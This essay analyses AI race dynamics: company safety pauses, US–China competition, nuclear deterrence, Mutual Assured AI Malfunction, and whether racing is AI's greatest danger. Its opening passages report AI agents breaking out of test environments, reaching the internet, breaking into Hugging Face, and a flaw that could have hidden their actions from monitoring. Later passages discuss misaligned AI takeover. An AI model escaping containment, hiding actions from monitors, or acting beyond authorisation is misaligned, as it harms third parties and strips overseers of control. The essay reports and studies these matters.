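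The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, so OpenAI's researchers also lost access to their best tools. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming on 1 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the two reviewers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

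OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its safety requirements slow down releases. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions set the companies back, but probably not by much. OpenAI's two pauses came to about 25 days, roughly an eighth of the average seven-month American lead over China, and parts of its work continued throughout. Holding back a finished model may have been more expensive, because the company had already paid to train it, though it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Each company stopped after problems with its own systems and started again once it thought it had dealt with them. Agreeing to go slower when nothing has gone wrong is harder to justify to investors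 and easier for a rival to exploit.

Some people in the industry want AI development to be paced. Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to do this. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees of frontier laboratories, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They petitioned the government rather than their own employers, which suggests they think no company can slow down alone.

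Amodei made a similar appeal on 12 September in "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay that angered Beijing. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

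Altman's reply shows that a competitor will sometimes match a precaution quickly. But this promise was easy to match, because evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down if the other did.

A more optimistic view of competition is that customers and the courts reward careful companies. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its network if the developer cannot keep its agents out of other people's networks. A developer may also have to pay for the damage its systems do. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, which is at least an embarrassment and gives the company and its rivals a strong commercial reason to improve containment.

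The argument is weaker for rare disasters. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. Customers also have trouble judging systems they never use, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### "China will win" as an argument against regulation

A law that bound every American developer could solve part of the problem, because a careful company would no longer fall behind less careful competitors at home. But the race with China has become a reason not to pass one. The Trump administration promised in its 2025 AI Action Plan to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In September 2026, after Amodei's essay, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, insisted that "We are leading China, and all others", and said that reining in AI required only a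 smart president. He took the same position in Shenzhen in November.

The argument against a safety law succeeds only if the law would slow American companies enough to endanger their lead, and if losing the lead would be worse than the accidents the law prevents. A duty to publish a safety plan takes staff time but hardly delays a model. OpenAI's new monitoring would not endanger the lead either. If a 20% overhead applied to all of the company's computing, its training compute would fall from roughly eleven times Moonshot's to about nine times. The argument is much stronger against a training ban that outlasted the American lead.

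The administration's hostility to regulation has sources other than fear of China. Rendall and colleagues recount that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, targeted all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI. The administration would have kept these employees if it had cared only about winning an AI race.

The politics have affected company policy too. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, it listed the "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons and complained that governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. It had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would require the same safeguards of every company. As that became less likely, Anthropic became less likely to be able to keep its more expensive promises without falling behind competitors. The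 argument about China can therefore weaken safety both by blocking a law and by discouraging companies from voluntarily doing what the law would have required.

Competition has not blocked every AI safety law. California, New York and the European Union have all started to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and these requirements draw heavily on the companies' voluntary policies. They make it easier to see when a company lowers its standards, but they generally do not limit how fast it may develop AI.

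The main federal result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can ignore its auditor, and the audit does little to reassure competitors that the company is being careful. Anthropic's policy describes a stronger system, in which third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

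### Which rivals do the companies fear?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on competitors refer to other developers without singling out China, and both companies' closest rivals are American. The changes in company policy are therefore more likely due to rivalry among American firms. Rivalry with China appears mainly in public arguments against regulation.

Competition between companies and competition between countries are connected, since an American company that wants looser rules can point to China, and a government that fears China is more willing to grant them. But they call for different remedies. The US government could limit competition among American laboratories by law without China's agreement, as long as the resulting delay was shorter than the American lead. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within one country, but that this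 is much harder between countries, because no government has authority over all the competitors.

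## Could a lead in AI bring dominance, and would rivals fight to prevent it?

A country far ahead in AI might become much richer and win conventional battles more easily, but nuclear weapons would probably still protect its rivals from conquest. Nuclear weapons also make it unlikely that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. But leaders' beliefs matter as much as AI's actual capabilities. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy within a year might take risks it would otherwise never consider. Some strategists hope to turn this fear into deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any attempt at dominance.

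### How a lead could become decisive

Arguments for a decisive strategic advantage usually begin with AI that does AI research. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the first country to build such AI could keep extending its lead. Rendall and colleagues quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think continued scaling would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a seven-month lead, the recent American average, would amount to almost six years of ordinary progress.

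Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had only moderately better technology but lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is a poor guide to a war with China or Russia.

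To dominate a nuclear power, the leading country would also have to prevent it from retaliating. Superintelligent hackers might disable its weapons or the systems that command them. Better sensors and analysis might find all its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Or a nearly perfect missile defence might stop any missiles it launched.

### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

James Fearon thinks a lead in AI is unlikely to bring dominance over a rival with nuclear weapons (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). He argues that a nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so its survival no longer depends on the size of its economy or armed forces. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet no American president could safely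 invade it. Fearon argues that this would remain true even if AGI made America vastly richer.

He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Fearon suggests countermeasures to each of the proposed routes to dominance, though they leave some doubts.

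| Route | Countermeasures | Remaining doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking weapons or command systems | Isolate them from outside networks, encrypt messages, keep codes on paper | AI might manipulate or blackmail the people who run them |
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Use decoys, move weapons at random, hide reserves, keep submarines in large lakes | The defender might not have enough time |
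| Missile defence | Build more missiles, add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably | New weapons could set off an arms race or cause accidents |

An attacker would also need almost perfect reliability. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the odds.

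A first strike that destroyed only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal would not be good enough for most leaders. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* points out that even if a strike were 95% effective, the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage. If the arsenal had 600 warheads, 30 would survive.

Hacking is the most worrying route because a single flaw in a command system could let an attacker disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the victim could eventually repair its systems. The attacker would therefore have to follow up quickly with physical strikes or overthrow the victim's government.

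The best objection to Fearon is that his countermeasures take time. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leading country might then build new weapons faster than its rival could build defences against them. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country would need two to five years to escape nuclear deterrence after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

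The leader would have to keep its lead for two to five years, but that lead is now only months long, and the rival could use the same years to hide or add weapons. Pimpale's scenario would work only if AI research widened the gap considerably. The leader would also have to turn new designs into working weapons. Fearon emphasises that this requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, which cleverer AI would not necessarily speed up.

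Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical of any prediction. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can offer much protection. In Fearon's view, racing for such powers would not even make sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with them. This is a good argument against racing, but it gives little reason to feel safe.

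Fearon's argument is also mainly about conquest, and a country can lose its position without being invaded. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with thousands of nuclear warheads intact. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* would count China as almost totally disempowered if the Communist Party lost power or China ceased to be a great power. Nuclear weapons don't guarantee against either outcome. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda and subversion more effective, but he thinks they would mostly spread distrust rather than give anyone control.

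IAPS adds that being first by a week would not bring supremacy. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably remain a great power. A close race may therefore be safer in this respect than a decisive victory, even though close rivals take fewer precautions in the models of racing.

### Would a rival strike first?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A state that expects to be much weaker than its rival in five years may prefer to fight now, even if the rival promises to behave well, because the rival could break that promise once it was strong enough. The attack could be a cyberattack, sabotage or a missile strike rather than an invasion.

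Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when AGI might tempt a state to do this. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the four things they think matter most:

- **The expected shift in power.** A large, fast and lasting shift makes an attack more likely. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.
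- **Whether an attack would work.** A state has less reason to attack if its rival could soon rebuild.
- **What an attack would cost.** Retaliation by a nuclear power could cost more than losing the race.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A state is more likely to attack if it expects its rival to attack it, or to make extreme demands, once the rival is stronger.

Let D be the harm a state would suffer if its rival subjugated it, q the probability of subjugation, and r the proportion of that danger an attack would remove. Attacking is worthwhile only if rqD is greater than the losses the state expects from the attack.

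Suppose D is 100, q is 0.5 and r is 0.2, so the benefit of attacking is 10. If the attack carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war, which the state considers five times as bad as subjugation, the expected harm is 25 and the state holds back. But if its leaders come to believe that q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the benefit rises to 45 and they attack, even though the risk of nuclear war hasn't changed.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This makes sense, because a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons to defend its monopoly. A state that was behind would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast. If they are right, an American victory might not end the danger, because the United States might then be tempted to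 attack anyone who was about to catch up.

China may have little interest in attacking American AI projects. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that if Beijing plans to follow the Americans and copy what works, an attack would destroy the research it hopes to copy. Espionage would serve it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

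Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival but also less likely to prepare for a loss of control. They might change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage.

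People who want to warn governments about AI face a dilemma. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recognizes that a leader who takes powerful AI seriously may also become more willing to attack. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But American AI companies attract investment by talking about how powerful their systems will become, and the government has little control over what they say.

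Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more reassuring. It argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people expect because its enemies would adapt. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to hurry or to attack.

### Taiwan and automated weapons

AI could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan is the most likely place, because China claims the island and because its chip factories matter so much to the AI race. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

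Taiwan's chip factories give both the American and Chinese governments more to lose, but not equally. American companies rely heavily on the factories, while export controls have already cut China off from many of the best chips. A blockade or war that closed the factories might therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI, without any attack on American soil. China would still suffer badly from a war, so slowing American AI is more likely to be an extra motive for such a move than a sufficient one.

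AI might also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. But he expects AI to favour defenders over time, because invading troops have to move and expose themselves while defenders can stay hidden. The danger would be greatest if China acquired the new capability before Taiwan and the United States had adapted.

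Automation makes any such crisis harder to control. Faster weapons give commanders less time to check a warning or consult a president. Governments may respond by letting AI recommend or even make decisions, especially if they think rivals already have. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI may miss things that people understand intuitively, that adversaries can manipulate it, and that officials under pressure may trust it too much. A secret cyberattack could also leave a government confident in weapons that no longer work.

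The most dangerous step would be to automate nuclear launches. A country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might build a system to retaliate without them, and the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" is a precedent. Such a system would strengthen deterrence against a surprise attack but also make an accidental launch more likely. Some measures that could prove Fearon right about deterrence, including high alert levels and missiles that need no instructions after launch, would bring similar dangers.

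Governments have recognised this problem. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (discussed in Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But a person who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have little real control over the decision.

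### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that if uncertainty makes leaders misjudge their rivals, getting through the uncertain period quickly may help. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She would prefer fast, fairly open development, with published test results and other signs that let governments follow one another's progress.

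Kreps also thinks AGI could prevent wars once it exists. A president might use it to forecast how a blockade could escalate, or how a rival would probably interpret a military exercise. Governments could build their own systems, without having to share them, and agree on common methods for testing and comparing forecasts.

This argument depends mostly on openness, which a race may discourage. Kreps acknowledges that a government that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. The forecasts would also come too late to help in the period that worries her most. Even afterwards, Chinese leaders would have little reason to trust an American system's account of American intentions.

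Faster AI development shortens the uncertain period but makes the shift in power more abrupt, which is one of the conditions that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. If development takes half as long but the risk of war per year triples, the total risk rises by about half.

Kreps and her fellow contributor Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Kreps has a stronger case for openness than for speed. Brundage considers speed dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security, and if his forecast is even roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so hurrying would save little time.

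### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence through sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later joined Meta.

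They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the rival could control it. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the AI might endanger everyone, including the states that had not built it. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that knew this would have little reason to start. The possible responses form a ladder:

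1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, to make its AI projects fail without an open confrontation.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, with the threat of a wider war behind them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already approaching mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but that keeping it stable would take care. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside them. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

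The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important respect. Under MAD, neither side attacked because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in response to a research project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. He had already criticised MAIM in 2025 with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller. They and other critics focus on four conditions that MAIM would have to meet.

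#### Can states see a rival's progress?

Satellites can show a large data centre, but not which model is running inside it or how capable that model is. A better training method could bring a sudden improvement without any new buildings. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence on AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Even developers can be slow to understand their own systems. After a monitoring alert, OpenAI took more than three weeks to find evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than the developer. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that inspections or other forms of transparency would help, but governments that trusted each other enough to allow them might be able to agree on limits without threatening sabotage.

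#### Is there a clear red line?

A government needs to know what it must not do, and its rival needs to know when to respond. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment that would obviously justify an attack. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise suggests people may recognise superintelligence only gradually.

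David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has examined what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. One change would be to draw the red line earlier. If the line is AI that improves itself without human help, a rival might have only weeks to notice and respond. A breach of a limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to detect, but such a limit would also stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that used less.

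Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to communicate their intentions clearly, which would reduce mistakes. But Mueller points out that a precise red line lets a rival safely go right up to it. A vague one might make the rival more cautious but also lead to more misunderstandings.

#### Would sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hitting only the largest data centres would be easier, but the rival could move its work elsewhere. A state that delayed its rival by six months would need to attack again every six months or persuade the rival to give up.

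Cyberattacks are cheaper and less likely to start a war, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether they would be enough. AI may improve the defences against them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. If a state reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it might be able to block any later attempt to stop it.

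Protecting data centres would therefore weaken MAIM, but it might prevent war. Burdette and Demelash recommend scattering and hardening them and building spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less. Under MAIM, a government might deliberately leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. A government cannot fully do both, and American companies would object to leaving expensive buildings exposed.

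#### Would the victim hold back?

MAIM keeps the peace only if a government does not respond to an attack on its AI project by starting a larger war. Building data centres away from cities could reduce civilian deaths and make restraint easier. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those attacks offer little guidance on how Washington or Beijing would react to an attack on its own territory, because they were part of an existing war and hit countries without nuclear weapons.

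Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return might not deter it. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to destroy the leader's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, which makes escalation more likely.

Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it is also a poor warning, because a government that mistakes it for a technical fault learns nothing about its rival's red lines. Engineers might also make the opposite mistake and blame foreign agents for a training run that failed because of a fault in their own software. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that such suspicions would produce what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

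#### Is MAIM stable?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in an April 2025 critique that "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since answered the critics in an article. MAIM's defenders rightly point out that states can interfere with a rival's AI without striking hundreds of buildings. Espionage and limited cyberattacks need few resources, so governments may well try them even if these are unlikely to stop a project. Military strikes are a much less credible threat, because it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over a research programme that looks harmless.

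MAIM also depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, no single step is worth a war. If it is extremely fast, other states may not be able to respond in time. MAIM is most plausible at a speed in between, where a state can see a rival's decisive advantage coming and still has several months to prevent it. Nobody knows whether AI will develop that way, so relying on MAIM alone would be risky.

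Mazarr proposes a different approach. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would improve its intelligence gathering, keep its AI competitive, and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Better cyber defences and emergency services would be useful however fast AI developed, and they would threaten other countries less than new missiles would. But if both governments have to stay competitive to feel safe, each may mistake the other's efforts to keep up for an attempt to pull ahead.

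## Is the race the most serious danger from AI?

Some opponents of racing rank the race above everything else that could go wrong with AI. *Who’s Driving?* (2025) comes close to this. It describes catastrophic competition between developers as "a more immediate existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future) than misaligned AI, because competition could bring disaster before alignment even becomes the problem. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

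1. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely at once.
2. Racing blocks the remedies, which need time, openness and cooperation.
3. Without the race, these dangers would be much smaller.
4. So the race is the most serious danger from AI.

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest recent case for the first two steps. They build on *Against racing to AGI*, which two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, wrote in 2025. Neither paper ranks the race above all other dangers or looks closely at what would happen without it.

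### Several catastrophes at once

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They describe five ways AI could cause one.

| Danger | How a race could add to it | Would alignment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | Developers spend less time and effort on alignment | Yes |
| A group uses aligned AI to dominate everyone else | Governments put a decisive advantage ahead of safeguards | No |
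| A state attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI | Each side fears that the other will dominate it | No |
| One disruption after another makes societies collapse | Institutions have less time to recover between shocks | No |
| People gradually hand over control to aligned AI | Anyone who keeps humans in charge falls behind | No |

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses a takeover by misaligned AI still has to address the other four. Small risks also add up. If the five dangers were independent, and each had a 2% chance of happening without a race and a 4% chance with one, a race would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 10% to about 18%. Avoiding a danger once also doesn't remove it for good, because the first AGI might be safe but a more powerful successor might not be.

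Miles Brundage reaches a similar conclusion in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, but he lists different dangers. They include AI-assisted terrorist attacks and a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other too fast for people to intervene, like the trading programs in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He thinks fierce competition makes all of these dangers more likely.

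### Why remedies need time

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, the work that makes AI safe. Researchers need capable models to study, and future AI may do much of the research itself.

*Against racing to AGI* answers that the pace still matters. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so developers reach every level of capability having done less safety work. This holds even if only the last few generations matter, because the race also shortens the time researchers have with those, unless the leader uses its lead to pause.

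Many safety methods also depend on developers being able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Tests show how close developers are to that level, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold back, keeps them below it. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if its developer would lose too much by withholding it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can hold back for a few weeks, but some alignment problems might take years to solve.

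Political remedies are even slower. Better AI might help people deliberate, but it cannot by itself pass a law or get the United States and China to agree on terms that would give the loser of the race no reason to attack. Public debate also requires information that developers in the race would rather keep secret.

### Would the dangers be smaller without a race?

The formal models of racing cannot show whether the race is the most serious danger from AI, because they assume that the danger comes from racing. In the 2013 model, for example, a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety.

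Expert estimates help only a little. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allowed ten years of safety work, and at 75% if there was almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's guesses. The gap between them also can't be attributed to the race alone, because a developer without rivals can still neglect safety. Three hypothetical cases help separate the causes.

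If China gave up frontier AI but American companies kept competing, the danger of a great-power war over AI would largely disappear, and the companies would lose their favourite argument against regulation. But they would still be under pressure from each other. Brundage observed in 2025 that outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to competition and part to more mature testing. Gan's model produces its 75% chance of catastrophe with three competing laboratories and no foreign government. China's withdrawal would therefore do little to prevent a loss of control unless Washington used the opportunity to restrain its own companies.

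A developer with no rival could test its models for as long as it liked, but it might still hurry, to earn profits sooner or to please a president who wanted results before an election. It could also misjudge its own system, with no competitor to expose the mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make people complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. They also acknowledge that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

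Such a monopoly would be hard to preserve. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. As algorithms improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Finally, suppose two states race but alignment turns out to be easy. This removes only the first danger in the table, and it could make others worse. A government has little to gain from building a superintelligence that nobody can control, but if the winner's AI does exactly as it is told, the winner can use it to dominate others, and the state that expects to lose has more reason to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may make catastrophic misuse more likely. The race would still be dangerous, but it would matter much more who won.

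So the third step of the argument is only partly right. Ending the rivalry between states would greatly reduce the danger of war, but the danger of losing control of AI would probably fall much less unless companies stopped racing too. Neither change would protect people from a careless or tyrannical monopolist.

### What "most serious" means

People who call the race the most serious danger may mean that it is the worst outcome, the largest cause of bad outcomes, or the cause that people can do the most to change.

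The race is a cause of bad outcomes, as smoking is a cause of diseases, so it cannot itself be the worst outcome. Rendall and colleagues also treat it as a cause. They write that losing control of superintelligence "could be far worse" than losing the race or fighting a war, and they treat the race as making all three more likely.

The race could be the largest cause of danger from AI, but that is hard to establish because the causes reinforce one another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if states race and alignment is hard, 5% if alignment is hard but nobody races, and 4% if states race but alignment is easy. Starting from the worst case, ending the race removes 15 percentage points of risk, and making alignment easy removes 16. The two add up to more than 20 because either change alone would prevent many of the same disasters. Someone could therefore truthfully blame most of the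 danger on either the race or the difficulty of alignment.

It is easier to argue that the race is the danger people can most change than that it is the most serious one. Research may help with alignment, but nobody can choose how hard the problem is. Governments and companies do choose how fast to develop AI. However, they choose separately, and one side's restraint may achieve little if the other keeps racing.

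*Against racing to AGI* treats this problem as a stag hunt. Under the paper's payoffs, a country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't recommend racing even then, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would change the payoffs. They also argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This second argument is persuasive if they are right that no AGI race between states has begun, but it would be much weaker if a rival government were already running a crash programme.

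### Other candidates for the greatest danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, even a patient developer without rivals would fail, only later, and Greenblatt's 7% is far too low.

The race would still matter, because it stands in the way of the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But merely slowing down would not be enough. Extra time helps most if alignment is difficult but achievable with several more years of work. It makes little difference if alignment is easy or if it is impossible with current methods. Nobody knows which of these is true, which is itself a reason to want more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that decisive evidence can exist before much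 more capable systems do.

Others fear concentrated power more than competition. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on coups in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal only to himself, possibly with armies of robots and drones. Such a leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

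A race for a decisive strategic advantage is partly a race for this kind of power, and the secrecy it encourages would help anyone planning a coup. The objection still matters when choosing a remedy. If governments ended the race by merging all development into one project, they might create the monopoly a dictator would need. Equal limits on several developers would avoid this. People who mainly fear a foreign dictator often conclude instead that the democracies must win.

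Small groups may be a more immediate threat. Fearon expects the most worrying security effects of AGI to come from individuals and groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread so much distrust that governments can no longer function. Brundage adds that a terrorist needs only a model good enough to design a pathogen, not the best one, and that such models will probably spread faster than effective safeguards.

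Competition contributes to this danger when companies publish capable models to win users, and slower development would leave more time to prepare for epidemics. But slowing down would only postpone the problem, because any frontier capability eventually becomes cheap. Fearon also thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, so they could act despite their rivalry. Ending the race would probably do less to reduce this danger than to reduce the risk of war or loss of control.

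Another objection is that superintelligence is too speculative to rank against other dangers. Fearon calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition, and prefers to ask what even superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

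This is a good reason not to ignore superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is the most serious danger. The surveyed researchers have no more experience of such systems than anyone else. Fearon does not deny the danger either, and says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own. His objection weakens the case against racing less than it weakens most predictions about superintelligence, because several of the dangers of racing don't depend on superintelligence. Fast automated weapons could be enough to start a flash war, and a government could launch a preventive attack just because it believes its rival is about to dominate it.

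### The version that survives

The claim that the race is the most serious danger from AI is easiest to defend if the race includes companies as well as states. Competition among them is probably the cause of danger that governments could do most to reduce, provided they can get their rivals to slow down too. If they cannot, they may do more good through alignment research, protection against epidemics and legal limits on any one person's control of AI, because a country can pursue these alone.

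## Must the democracies win?

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still think the democracies have to win, because they fear a dictator with superintelligence even more. The argument is serious, but it rests on several premises, some much weaker than others.

### The case for winning

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would free a dictator from relying on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Robot police would always obey the dictator, and AI would check every citizen for signs of dissent and detect nearly every lie. Neither a coup nor an uprising could then remove him, so his dictatorship might be the first permanent one.

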